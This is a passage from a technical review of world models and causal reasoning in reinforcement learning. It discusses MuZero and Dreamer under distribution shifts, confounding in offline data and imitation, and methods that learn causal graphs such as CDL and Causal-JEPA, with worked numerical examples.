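They examined the search trees for that problem and found several reasons why MuZero did better than expected. The predicted value after the first action is correct, because the model has all the information the agent had when it chose that action. The learned policy also makes the search less likely to enter a bad branch, unless its first action is already the most probable one.

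Averaging also helps at first. In the earlier example with an agent that was right 90% of the time, the correct value of entering the forest is 0.425, while the confounded values of hugging and running are 0.85 and 0. After one evaluation of the forest itself, one try at running and three at hugging, the average is 0.595, still below the 0.6 for staying home. A fourth try at hugging raises the average to 0.64, so more search can lead to a worse decision.

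He and colleagues examined the model in settings where this confounding cannot occur. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully observed, so the initial state and the actions determined everything that followed. They then compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for action sequences with those the sequences earned.

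For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, which matched the lengths used in training (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout). He and colleagues also evaluated every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 in the other two games. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the policies that the same agent followed later. An agent planning with such a model can't easily recognize a better policy.

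To see how this affected decisions, they removed the learned policy's guidance from the search and replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than the same search with the true dynamics. With the guidance restored, planning with the learned model improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. In Breakout it brought no improvement.

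So the learned policy saves time and also keeps the search near actions for which the model has good data. These errors come from limited data and poor generalization, not confounding, so adding the missing input from the earlier repair would not fix them.

### Predictions after each kind of shift

For the agent's own actions, DreamerV3 roughly meets the conditions under which observational and interventional predictions agree. MuZero does too in a deterministic, fully observed environment, for actions it has tried often enough. Both systems are commonly called merely correlational because they learn by minimizing prediction error and contain no explicit causal graph, but that description is too sweeping for the agent's own actions.

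The criticism is much stronger for other variables. Suppose that in every training level of a game, red doors are locked and blue doors are open. The model may correctly predict the result of pushing each door. But if somebody paints a locked door blue, the model will probably predict that a push opens it, because blue doors were always open in its training data. Exploration doesn't help if the agent can't repaint doors.

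| Change | What Dreamer still predicts | What MuZero still predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy shift | Observations and rewards, if its state keeps what the old policy used and the data cover the new actions | Rewards and values for policies close to the old one; chance events can bias the rest |
| State shift | Whatever its networks happen to generalize to | The same, but only for rewards, values and policy |
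| Mechanism shift | Only what the changed rule does not affect; if just the reward rule changes, the observations | Only rewards and values that the changed rule does not affect |

Dreamer 4 provides some evidence on state shifts. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds but included the players' actions only for the main one, the Overworld. The other two, the Nether and the End, look very different. They compared this version with one trained on all the actions and one trained on none. In those two worlds, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement from having all the actions, on two measures of image similarity. What the model learned about the effects of actions in the Overworld therefore transferred well to the other worlds. An earlier version trained without any video of the Nether did poorly there.

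In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) changed the conditions for DreamerV3 agents that had finished training. In a version of Lunar Lander with image input, they applied a sudden force to the spacecraft. It ended up so far to the right that the model predicted it would disappear. This is a failure under state shift because the force had ended by then.

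They also tested mechanism shifts. When they raised gravity by 50%, a simulated walker fell to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up, and the prediction errors for observations and rewards rose. In another test, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball in place. The average observation error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. The largest errors were in the elbow's rotational velocity, while predictions for the wrist and the base of the arm hardly changed. But the real motion of the wrist and base had hardly changed either, so this does not show that the model had a separate mechanism for each joint.

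### The Tape benchmark

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tests mechanism shift more cleanly. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates all the cells at once, each based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0, and only an exact match counts as strict success. The rule stays fixed within an episode but changes between episodes, and the test uses 30 rules that never occurred in training.

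A DreamerV3-style agent succeeded in 6.2% of episodes with the training rules and 3.6% with new ones, averaged over 20 training runs. A planner that knew the true rule reached 18.7%. The agent trailed the planner by about 15 points with the new rules, but it already trailed by 12.5 points with the training rules, so the rule change explains at most a small part of the gap.

Six agents without a world model also did worse on the new rules, losing between 2.4 and 2.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the Dreamer-style agent. However, the Dreamer-style agent's proportional loss was among the largest. The new rules may also be harder, since 22 of the 30 produce chaotic behavior.

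A stronger planner could exceed 18.7%. At each step, this one tried 512 random action sequences, looked only eight steps ahead and took the first action of the best sequence. It also knew the rule from the start, whereas the agents had to work it out. In a smaller check with one episode for each new rule, a planner with the true dynamics succeeded in only 2 of 30 episodes. Thirty episodes are too few to tell how large the gap is on those rules.

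The Dreamer-style agent is also an imperfect stand-in for the original. It trained for only 200,000 steps, and Pan lists discrete latent variables, which are standard in DreamerV3, among the improvements still to try.

The benchmark shows that training on many rules did not teach this agent to identify and use a new one reliably. Its model's one-step prediction error was 0.15 on new rules and 0.12 on training rules, and the error grew about fourfold over 16 imagined steps. Missing information probably doesn't explain this, because a single update typically reveals the whole rule. A rule specifies the result for just eight patterns of three cells, and a random row of 32 cells usually contains all eight.

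Pan also tested a controller that kept a list of candidate rules, updated their probabilities after every step and chose actions partly to learn more about the rule. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes with training rules and 20.2% with new ones, beating the planner that knew the rule. This makes explicitly inferring the rule a promising approach to this task, but Pan's controller was given the exact form of the possible rules, while the Dreamer-style agent had to learn it from data.

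## Learning the effects of actions from another agent's records

Dreamer and MuZero usually learn from their own experience, so their inputs contain nearly everything that influenced their actions. Records of someone else's actions may omit things that person saw and responded to. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of drivers who brake when they see somebody waiting to cross the road. A camera with a narrower view than the driver's captures the pedestrian only after the driver brakes. A robot that learns from the camera may infer that braking makes people appear, and that it can avoid collisions by never braking.

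### A treatment that looks harmful

An invented medical case shows how large the error can be. Half of the patients with a disease are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors can see how severe each case is, but the records don't include severity. The doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the probability of recovery in both groups, from 0.3 to 0.6 for severe patients and from 0.8 to 0.9 for mild ones.

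In the records, 90% of treated patients are severe cases, and treated patients recover at a rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63. Untreated patients recover at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75. A model trained on these records would therefore predict better recovery without treatment. But the ranking reverses, as it did for the sprinkler, when everyone is treated or no one is: treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, and treating no one gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

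More records would only make the recovery rates, 0.63 with treatment and 0.75 without, more precise. Doctors would produce exactly the same records if they chose patients by tossing a coin and the treatment lowered recovery from 0.75 to 0.63, and then the best policy would be to treat no one. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, construct a similar pair of worlds that fit the same data but have different best actions. They call the resulting uncertainty "delphic". Unlike the uncertainty from a small sample, it remains with infinite data. Using records from a more skilled actor does not solve the problem either. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that adding good-quality records did not help standard algorithms when key factors were hidden.

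### What the records alone can establish

The table splits the patients by what their doctors chose. The records contain only two of its four recovery rates.

| Doctors' choice | Share of patients | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.5 | 0.63 (recorded) | 0.35 (never recorded) |
| Don't treat | 0.5 | 0.87 (never recorded) | 0.75 (recorded) |

Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × q, where q is the rate at which the patients whom doctors left untreated would have recovered with treatment. Someone who has only the records knows nothing about q except that it lies between 0 and 1. The rate for treating everyone is therefore between 0.315 and 0.815. The same reasoning puts the rate for treating no one between 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.875. In general,

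P(a, y) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(a, y) + 1 − P(a).

The true values, 0.75 and 0.55, lie inside these bounds, but the two ranges overlap from 0.375 to 0.815, so we can't tell from them whether to treat. Without further assumptions, we can never prove from the records that one action is better than another, whatever the numbers. This is because the lower bound for an action a is at most P(a), and the upper bound for a different action b is at least 1 − P(b), which is never less than P(a).

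Gasse and colleagues prove a version of these bounds for sequences of actions, in which the known share of cases is the product of the action probabilities at each step. If the recorded actor chose each action in a five-step plan with probability 0.5, that share is about 3%, and the bounds are almost useless. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states more generally that finding the effect requires either causal assumptions or additional information. The remedies differ in which of these they require.

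### Adding a few experiments

A randomized trial would show the effects of an action directly, but trials are expensive. Gasse and colleagues combine many records with a small amount of the agent's own experience by fitting one model to both, with a hidden variable z for whatever the agent can't observe. The rules by which z changes and produces observations are the same for both kinds of data. Only the rule for choosing actions differs, because it may depend on z in the records but not in the agent's own experience. The hidden variable that accounts for the records must therefore also fit the agent's own experience. To predict the effect of an action, the agent averages over z, treating the action as chosen without access to z, as in its own experience.

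This requires labels showing which agent produced which data, an environment that works the same way in both sets of data, and at least as many possible values for z as the true hidden state has. Models with hidden variables are also generally hard to fit.

In the main example, button A opens a door when a light is red, which is 60% of the time, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colorblind learner watches somebody who presses A 90% of the time when the light is red and 40% of the time when it is green. From these observations, the learner can bound the probability that pressing each button opens the door, which is between 0.54 and 0.84 for A and between 0.24 and 0.94 for B. The learner then tries each button ten times and, by bad luck, each one works five times. Since 0.5 is below the lower bound for A, the learner raises its estimate for A to 0.54, leaves B at 0.5, and correctly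 prefers A.

Gasse and colleagues tested the method on this problem and on one where the agent chooses between two doors. Opening the door with a tiger behind it carries a penalty of 100 points, and opening the one with a treasure earns 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. With 512 records of a good but imperfect expert, their method needed fewer experiments to reach an accurate model and a high reward than using experiments alone or simply pooling all the data.

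They report that it matched or beat the alternatives whatever the recorded agent was like, but their detailed results include exceptions. When that agent acted at random, nothing confounded the records, and pooling learned faster in the tiger problem. When the agent in the door problem succeeded only with A, pooling gave a less accurate model but a better policy, because A was the right choice. When the agent in the tiger problem never opened the correct door, the pooled model was so pessimistic that its policy was mostly to listen, which carries only a small penalty. With few experiments, the more accurate model led to more risk-taking and a lower reward.

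### Reweighting and proxies

Records sometimes contain an accidental experiment. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to their health, some patients skip a drug their doctors prescribed and others take it without a prescription. If the records include both the prescription and what each patient took, they fill all four cells of the table. Averaging each column then gives 0.75 and 0.55. This is backdoor adjustment, with the prescription as the intended action.

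Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, turn this idea into weights for training. Let a be the actor's choice and m what actually happened as a result, such as the dose taken. They multiply each record's contribution to the loss by

w = Σₐ′ P(s′, r | s, m, a′) · P(a′ | s) / P(s′, r | s, m, a).

This gives more weight to outcomes that are rarer in the records than they would be under intervention. The method requires a known causal graph and a record of the intermediate variable m. The choice must affect the outcome only through m, and every combination of choice and m must be possible. The hidden factor must also affect m only through the choice, so the method fails if patients skip the drug because they already feel better.

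Zhu and colleagues designed tasks that meet these conditions. In one, a rider tries to swing a pendulum upright but makes irrational moves when afraid or bored. The rider receives extra reward as encouragement at those moments, so irrational moves appear to increase reward. The machine sometimes executes a random action instead of the rider's, which provides the accidental experiment. Reweighting raised the return of conservative Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, in all 16 versions of the task. In the main version the return rose from −98.5 to 180.1, and the smallest gain was from 119.2 to 126.5.

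Another approach uses proxies, which are noisy clues to the hidden state. In *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, Lu, Min and colleagues (2024) use past and current observations as proxies. From these they estimate "bridge functions", which depend only on recorded variables but give the correct value of a policy. These functions exist only if the proxies carry enough information about the hidden state. The records must also cover the situations that the best policy would reach. Under these assumptions, they prove that the learned policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes. They did not measure returns.

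### Planning for the worst case

Without experiments, accidents or proxies, an agent can still plan for the worst environment that fits the records. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute a lower bound on the value of each action:

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) · (average recorded reward + γ · average value of the next state) + (1 − P(a | s)) · (lowest possible reward + γ · value of the worst next state).

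The first part uses what happened when the recorded actor chose action a. The second covers when the actor chose something else, and assumes that a would have led to the worst possible outcome. The method requires a known minimum reward and a finite set of actions, and assumes the hidden factors are redrawn at each step.

For the patients, the lower bound on the recovery rate is 0.315 with treatment and 0.375 without it, so this planner would treat no one. The resulting recovery rate of 0.55 is above the guaranteed 0.375, but the regret is 0.20. The guarantee limits how badly the policy can do, but it does not ensure that the policy picks the better action.

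In the Atari game Pong, Li and colleagues hid the opponent from the learner but not from the expert who supplied the records. The expert hit the ball towards the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so center shots looked better than they were. Standard deep Q-networks failed to learn an effective policy from these records. Across twelve Atari games with hidden information, the pessimistic version consistently outperformed the standard one. The bound favors actions that the recorded actor chose often and successfully, which probably helped here because the actor was an expert. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover Pong, because the opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next.

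Pace and colleagues use a milder form of pessimism. They train several models that explain the records with different hidden variables, and lower the value of an action in proportion to how much the models disagree about it. They report better policies on a sepsis-treatment benchmark. The penalty works only if the models differ enough, because models that all learn the same wrong explanation will not disagree.

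### Causal confusion in imitation

An agent can also ignore outcomes and copy the recorded actor by training a network to predict the actor's choice from the observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the best-known failure of this method. A network learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake only when the light is already on. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

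De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in several control tasks and games to reproduce the effect. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves on new recordings but lowered its score in play. They also cite earlier driving experiments in a realistic video game, where a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not, but had 6.5 collisions compared with the other network's 3.4.

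Their remedy was to train a policy that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then run versions that ignore different inputs in the environment to find out which inputs matter. In two simple control tasks, a few dozen episodes were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost reward. The method works much worse if the inputs mix several factors.

Researchers disagree about whether this is confounding. Gasse and colleagues argue that it is not, because the imitator sees everything the expert saw. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, meaning that the imitator reaches situations that are rare in the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) instead treats the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder of the brake light and the braking. The answer depends on whether the imitator can see the hazard. If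 it can, enough recordings of a hazard with the light still off would correct the mistake, but no number of recordings would if only the driver can see the hazard.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) shows that when the imitator's measurements are noisy, copying can also remain biased after conditions change, however many demonstrations there are. The paper's proxy-based method agreed with the expert more often on intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions, but the study did not measure patient outcomes. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some current general-purpose robot policies still rely on shortcuts, such as tying their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignoring the instruction, and no fix for one shortcut has been shown to work on another.

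### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A model that imitates an expert may also mistake its own actions for the expert's. In the earlier game with a prize and a frog, this mistake made the model certain that its random guess was right. Ortega and colleagues use an example with five slot machines to show how the error builds up. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best, but the model doesn't. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

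Suppose the model picks machine 3 first. If it treats this as the expert's choice, its confidence that machine 3 is best rises from 0.2 to 0.6 before it sees any result. If the machine then pays nothing, confidence falls only to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.33.

The failed attempt left the model more confident than when it started, whereas using the result alone as evidence would have lowered its confidence to 0.08. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that mistakenly counted its own picks as evidence mostly played a wrong machine in two. When it treated its picks as interventions, it explored more and ended up favoring the best machine in all three.

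Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to avoid the mistake if an expert is available during training. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss compares the model's prediction with the expert's choice. The episode then continues from the model's own action. Fixed recordings don't allow this, because they don't show what would have followed a different action. Switching to another recording that begins with that action doesn't work either, because the best machine may be different in that recording.

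Further training can help if the model can interact with the environment. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends first learning the structure of a task from recordings, which takes a lot of data, and then fine-tuning online on the correct distribution, which removes the delusion with little further training.

### Video without action labels

Video is plentiful, but it rarely comes with a record of the actions. Latent-action models are designed to infer them. One network compares two successive frames and produces a short code for what changed, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Researchers hope the code will correspond to the action.

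The code may represent some change other than the action's effect. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) tests this with moving backgrounds, changing colors and a shaking camera. The codes recover the true actions without these distractions, but may not with them. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes earlier findings that models may encode noise instead of the action if the noise varies more. If the code represents the wind, a planner that searches over codes will treat the wind as something the agent can control.

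A small number of action labels can help to prevent this. In *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories*, Alles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on simulated robot data, only 5% of which had action labels. Its policies had an average normalized return of 62.4. A similar method averaged 45.9 when it used only the labeled data and 63.3 when it had every label. The gain was uneven, and on expert recordings of a running robot the new method did worse than the one that used only labeled data. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) extends the approach to varied real-world video. Once a controller had been trained to translate known actions into codes, the model planned about as well as models trained with action labels.

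These results address missing labels, not hidden confounding. Even if a video shows which patients received treatment, it doesn't show which of them were severely ill. Alles and colleagues gave their model the robot's full state and the rewards, which ordinary video lacks.

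## Models that learn which variables affect which

A world model can correctly predict the effects of familiar actions and still depend on irrelevant variables, such as the color of a locked door. Some methods try to prevent this by learning the environment's causal graph as well as its dynamics. The model then predicts each variable only from its apparent direct causes, which should make it more reliable after a state shift.

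### How a dense model goes wrong

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model predicts the next angle of door A from everything in the room, although only the door's current angle and the robot's action affect it.

If both doors always stand at the same angle as each other in the training data, the rules "door A stays where it is" and "door A moves to the average of the two angles" fit equally well when nobody touches the doors, so the model could learn either one. If somebody then leaves door A at 40° and door B at 10°, the second rule wrongly predicts that door A will swing to 25°. The doors still work the same way, so the error comes entirely from the false dependence on door B.

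An irrelevant variable can distort a model's predictions even if it isn't correlated with anything. If the robot trained only in the morning, the data do not constrain how the network responds to afternoon clock readings, so those readings may change its prediction for the door.

Deleting the arrows from door B and the clock to door A removes both errors, although more varied training data might also remove them. Deleting these arrows doesn't help if door A itself is at an unfamiliar angle or if its hinge has become stiffer. Deleting a true arrow makes predictions worse.

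### Causal Dynamics Learning

Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), by Wang and colleagues, starts from a state already divided into variables, such as joint angles and object positions. It trains a separate network to predict each variable's next value from the action and all the current variables. The network turns each input into a vector of 64 or 128 numbers, takes the largest number in each position across the vectors, and predicts the next value from the result. CDL masks an input by setting every number in its vector to −∞, so that the input can't affect the maximum. Each network can therefore predict from any subset of the inputs, and testing every pair among d variables takes d networks instead of about d².

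Training jointly improves predictions made from all the inputs, from all but one randomly chosen variable, and from only the variables that currently look like direct causes.

The method then scores each possible arrow by how much the prediction suffers without it. This score is the conditional mutual information:

CMI(i → j) = E[log p(s′ⱼ | s, a) − log p(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a)].

E is the average over recorded transitions held back from training. If the score reaches a threshold ε, the method draws an arrow from variable i to variable j. It tests the action in the same way.

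Masking hides a value from the network without changing the environment, so it is not an intervention. Wang and colleagues prove that the test nevertheless finds true causes under certain assumptions. The later variable can't be the cause of variable i, because variable i comes earlier in time. Another variable can't explain the dependence by influencing both variables, because the state is fully observed and the test accounts for all the other current variables. A hidden factor, such as the unrecorded severity of a patient's illness, would invalidate this argument. The proof also assumes that variables do not affect each other within a single time step, that none of them duplicates information in the others, and that each one affects its own next value.

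### The test on two variables

Let A and B be binary variables. A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B equals A 90% of the time. The next value of A equals its current value, and B has no effect on it.

With both inputs, a perfect model gives the correct next value a probability of 1. With A masked, it has to guess from B. It then gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0.1 in the other 10%, so the score for A is

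0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits.

Masking B does not change the prediction of A's next value, because A's current value already determines it, so the score for B is zero. The test finds the correct causal arrow even though B alone predicts A's next value with 90% accuracy.

The more closely B follows A, the less the model's predictions worsen when A is hidden. The score for A falls to 0.081 bits at 99% agreement and 0.011 at 99.9%, so with a threshold of 0.03 bits, the method would miss the true arrow at 99.9%. At 100%, both scores are zero, and the test finds no cause even though the model predicts perfectly. More records of the same kind will not help, so someone has to intervene to make A and B differ.

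Assuming that every variable affects its own next value would solve the problem in this small example. But the same problem would arise if A and B were both possible causes of a third variable, and the assumption would not solve it.

### Exploring, simplifying the state and planning

The agent therefore needs to seek out informative data. CDL trains an exploration policy with the reward

r = tanh(τ · Σⱼ log[p(s′ⱼ | s, a) / p(s′ⱼ | estimated causes of j)]),

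where τ sets the scale and tanh keeps the reward bounded. The reward is high where the dense prediction is better than the sparse one, which suggests that the graph lacks an arrow. A more common approach rewards the agent for any large prediction error, but this can attract it to events that are simply random.

Once the method has a graph, it divides the variables into three groups. The first contains variables the robot can change through its actions, directly or indirectly, such as the angles of the doors. The second contains variables the robot can't change but that affect what its actions do, such as an obstacle that blocks a door. The method drops the rest, including the clock, and keeps the first two groups as a smaller state, called a state abstraction.

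For each new task, CDL keeps the dynamics model fixed and learns to predict rewards from the smaller state. The planner repeatedly draws new candidate action sequences that resemble the best ones so far. It planned three steps ahead in one of the two main test environments and one step ahead in the other.

Dropping the clock is a mistake if the robot earns a reward for opening a door at one o'clock. Wang and colleagues exclude such tasks, which they expect to be uncommon. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) find this too restrictive. A self-driving car can't change a traffic light, so CDL would drop the light from the car's state. CDL would also keep every object the agent can move, even if the task involves only one of them. The 2024 method applies the same masking test to the reward, then keeps only the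 variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. On robot-arm and other control tasks, agents using this smaller state learned almost as quickly as agents given the correct set of variables.

### How accurate were the graphs?

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two main environments. The chemical environment has ten objects with colors and positions. The agent changes the color of one object, and this can change the colors of others according to a hidden graph. In the manipulation environment, a robot arm is at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moves at random and three irrelevant markers. The main comparison method also learned a graph, but it was penalized for each arrow it used. Each result is an average over three training runs.

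CDL classified 99.1% to 100% of possible arrows correctly in the chemical environment, compared with 97.7% to 99.7% for the rival. The manipulation environment was harder:

| Measure, manipulation environment | CDL | Rival with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Possible arrows classified correctly | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| Drawn arrows that were real | 98.0% | 83.9% |
| Real arrows that it found | 61.2% | 45.9% |
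| Area under the ROC curve (all thresholds) | 0.805 | 0.893 |

The 90.2% accuracy overstates how well CDL recovered the graph. The other figures imply that only about 135 of the 552 possible arrows were real, so a method that drew no arrows would score about 75%. CDL missed about 50 of the real arrows. Wang and colleagues also chose each method's threshold by comparing its graph with the true one, which is impossible when the true graph is unknown. The rival method did better on the measure that covers all thresholds.

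Many of the missing arrows represented rare contacts, such as the fixed cube blocking the arm. The score is an average over steps, so it can be tiny for a strong but rare effect. If contact happens in 1% of steps and knowing the cube's position provides one bit of information in those steps, the score is 0.01 bits.

The exploration reward improved accuracy slightly, to 90.2%, compared with 89.1% for randomly chosen skills and 88.9% for a reward based on prediction error. The agent rewarded for prediction error kept moving the movable cube because the cube's motion was hard to predict, and it neglected the other two.

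### Prediction and return on unseen states

All the methods made similarly good predictions in familiar states. To create unseen states, Wang and colleagues moved the chemical objects or the table markers to new positions, then measured predictions for other variables that did not depend on those positions. CDL's accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy of dense models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex environments. In one version of the chemical environment, CDL was right 97.3% of the time in both familiar and unseen states, while the accuracy of a method that allowed each variable only one cause fell from 88.0% to 35.7%.

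This is the state shift that should most favor a sparse model, because a correct graph ignores all the unfamiliar inputs. The shift was also extreme, since chemical positions stayed within a small fraction of a unit from zero in training but had a standard deviation of 1,000 in the main test. The markers' new positions had a standard deviation of 1, which would have put roughly nine in ten off the table. One dense model, a graph neural network, still matched CDL at a standard deviation of 100 in the simplest chemical environment and 10 in the other two. In the manipulation environment, however, it did much worse than CDL even at a standard deviation of 1.

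CDL needed the least experience to learn to lift and stack cubes, though its advantage was smaller on two easier tasks. Its policies also earned the most reward on unseen states. These gains may not come from sparse dynamics alone, because CDL also predicted rewards from the smaller state, while the dense models' reward predictors included irrelevant variables that could make them less accurate.

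Some environments have no unnecessary dependencies between variables for a model to remove. Wang and colleagues also tested CDL on a grid where heavy objects push lighter ones, but light objects can block heavy ones at the edge. Every object can therefore affect every other, so CDL correctly learned a dense graph and had no advantage.

### Graphs that change with the state

A robot's hand affects a cube it is holding but not one across the room. A single causal graph for all situations has to include the arrow from hand to cube, so the model's predictions about the cube may depend on the hand even when the hand is far away. A local graph includes only the arrows that matter in the current state.

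In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues measured how common each kind of sparsity is in eight standard robot-control tasks. They used a simulator that calculates how much a tiny change in each current variable alters each next-step variable. In four tasks, every state variable affected every next-step variable at some point. In the other four, only 5% to 19% of these effects were always zero. Local sparsity, where an effect is zero only in some states, was more common. In a task with a ball on a string, for example, many effects vanished while the string was slack and returned when it went taut. The data came from trained policies with added noise, so some rarer effects may be missing.

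Ordinary neural networks learned very little of this sparsity. Pandaram and colleagues then trained networks both to predict the next state and to match the simulator's true effects. These networks were sparser, though still far less sparse than the simulator. Their predictions of the next state did not improve significantly, which weakens the case for sparsity in familiar conditions. The study did not test predictions after a shift in conditions or measure return.

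*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning a "meta-causal graph", a set of local graphs with a rule for choosing between them. For example, pushing a door opens it only when it is unlocked, so the locked and unlocked states have different graphs. An encoder turns the current state into a vector and finds the closest entry in a learned list. Each entry has its own graph, which determines the inputs for the next prediction.

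The agent looks for states where it is least certain whether one variable affects another. It then sets the first variable to a new value and checks whether the prediction for the second changes. Unlike masking, this is a real intervention because it changes the environment. But the agent must be able to set variables such as "door open" directly, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some states are unreachable and that interventions cost money or take time.

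The experiments measured both prediction and return, averaged over eight runs. The table shows results for one chemical task with two corrupted variables and a robot-arm task with objects that may be magnetic.

| Model | Chemical: accuracy on unseen states | Chemical: return | Robot arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one network | 28.7% | 7.4 | 2.10 |
| Dense, graph neural network | 29.2% | 6.9 | 2.23 |
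| Dense, one network per variable | 25.2% | 6.6 | 0.88 |
| CDL, fixed graph | 34.9% | 8.7 | 1.10 |
| "Oracle" | 34.6% | 8.5 | 0.95 |
| FCDL, local graphs | 50.7% | 11.2 | 2.77 |
| Meta-causal graph | 52.0% | 13.8 | 3.19 |

CDL did better than all three dense models in the chemical task, but in the robot-arm task its reward was only about half that of two of them. The "oracle", whose name suggests that it used the environment's true overall graph, did no better than CDL. A correct graph can therefore be of little use if it combines situations that work differently. The network design may also matter, since CDL's is closest to that of the dense model with one network per variable, which had the lowest reward of all.

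Local graphs improved both prediction and return. FCDL, an earlier method, also learns local graphs but doesn't seek out interventions. The meta-causal method's advantage over FCDL was small compared with the variation between runs, except perhaps in the robot-arm task. Removing the intervention checks lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 48.3% in another chemical task, but only from 52.0% to 50.4% in the one shown here. With four corrupted variables, accuracy was slightly higher without the checks. Zhao and colleagues did not report how removing the checks affected return. The full method also collects different data, so its advantage can't be attributed to the graphs alone.

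### Objects instead of given variables

The methods described so far receive a list of meaningful variables, but a camera supplies only pixels. Object-based models encode each image as a set of vectors called "slots", each of which comes to represent an object. They then predict how the slots change and affect one another.

Many of these models are called causal because they hide a slot or change part of an internal code. Hiding a slot only reduces the information available to the predictor. Changing a number in the code can represent an intervention only if that number stands for a single variable in the environment and the model's other variables respond as the real ones would.

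STICA, introduced in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026), uses policy and value networks that score each slot's relevance between 0 and 1 and multiply the attention the slot receives by that score. Training adjusts the scores to increase the policy's reward, so they measure relevance to the task. Nishimoto and Matsubara say explicitly that they do not mean "causality" in the sense of causal inference.

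Nishimoto and Matsubara measured return on eight tasks where a simulated robot has to reach targets or press buttons among obstacles. STICA averaged 11.9 over three runs and DreamerV3 averaged 10.2, though DreamerV3 was clearly better on one of the simplest tasks, scoring 19.1 to STICA's 13.6. In a separate task, pushing an object to a goal, STICA succeeded 33% of the time and DreamerV3 16%. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed components on two button tasks, they found that the relevance scores mattered a good deal and that an object-based world model alone brought only a marginal gain. Much of the improvement on those two tasks therefore came from how the policy used the objects. The study did not test whether the improvement would hold under a state shift.

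### Causal-JEPA

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses masking to make a model learn how objects interact. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts compressed representations instead of pixels. In training, Causal-JEPA hides an object's history except for its first appearance, which identifies the object. The model has to reconstruct the missing history from the other objects, as well as predict the future. If a hidden ball changed direction, for example, the model may be able to work this out from the movement of the ball that hit it.

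Nam and colleagues call hiding an object a "latent intervention", but it does not change how the object moved in the recording, so it is not an intervention in the causal sense. The model learns which other objects help predict the hidden one, and these may not be the ones that affect it. For example, if the wind moves two balloons together, the visible one helps predict the hidden one, but holding the visible one still would not stop the other. The model can also use later events to reconstruct earlier ones, so it can predict a cause from its effect. Nam and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim to identify true causes.

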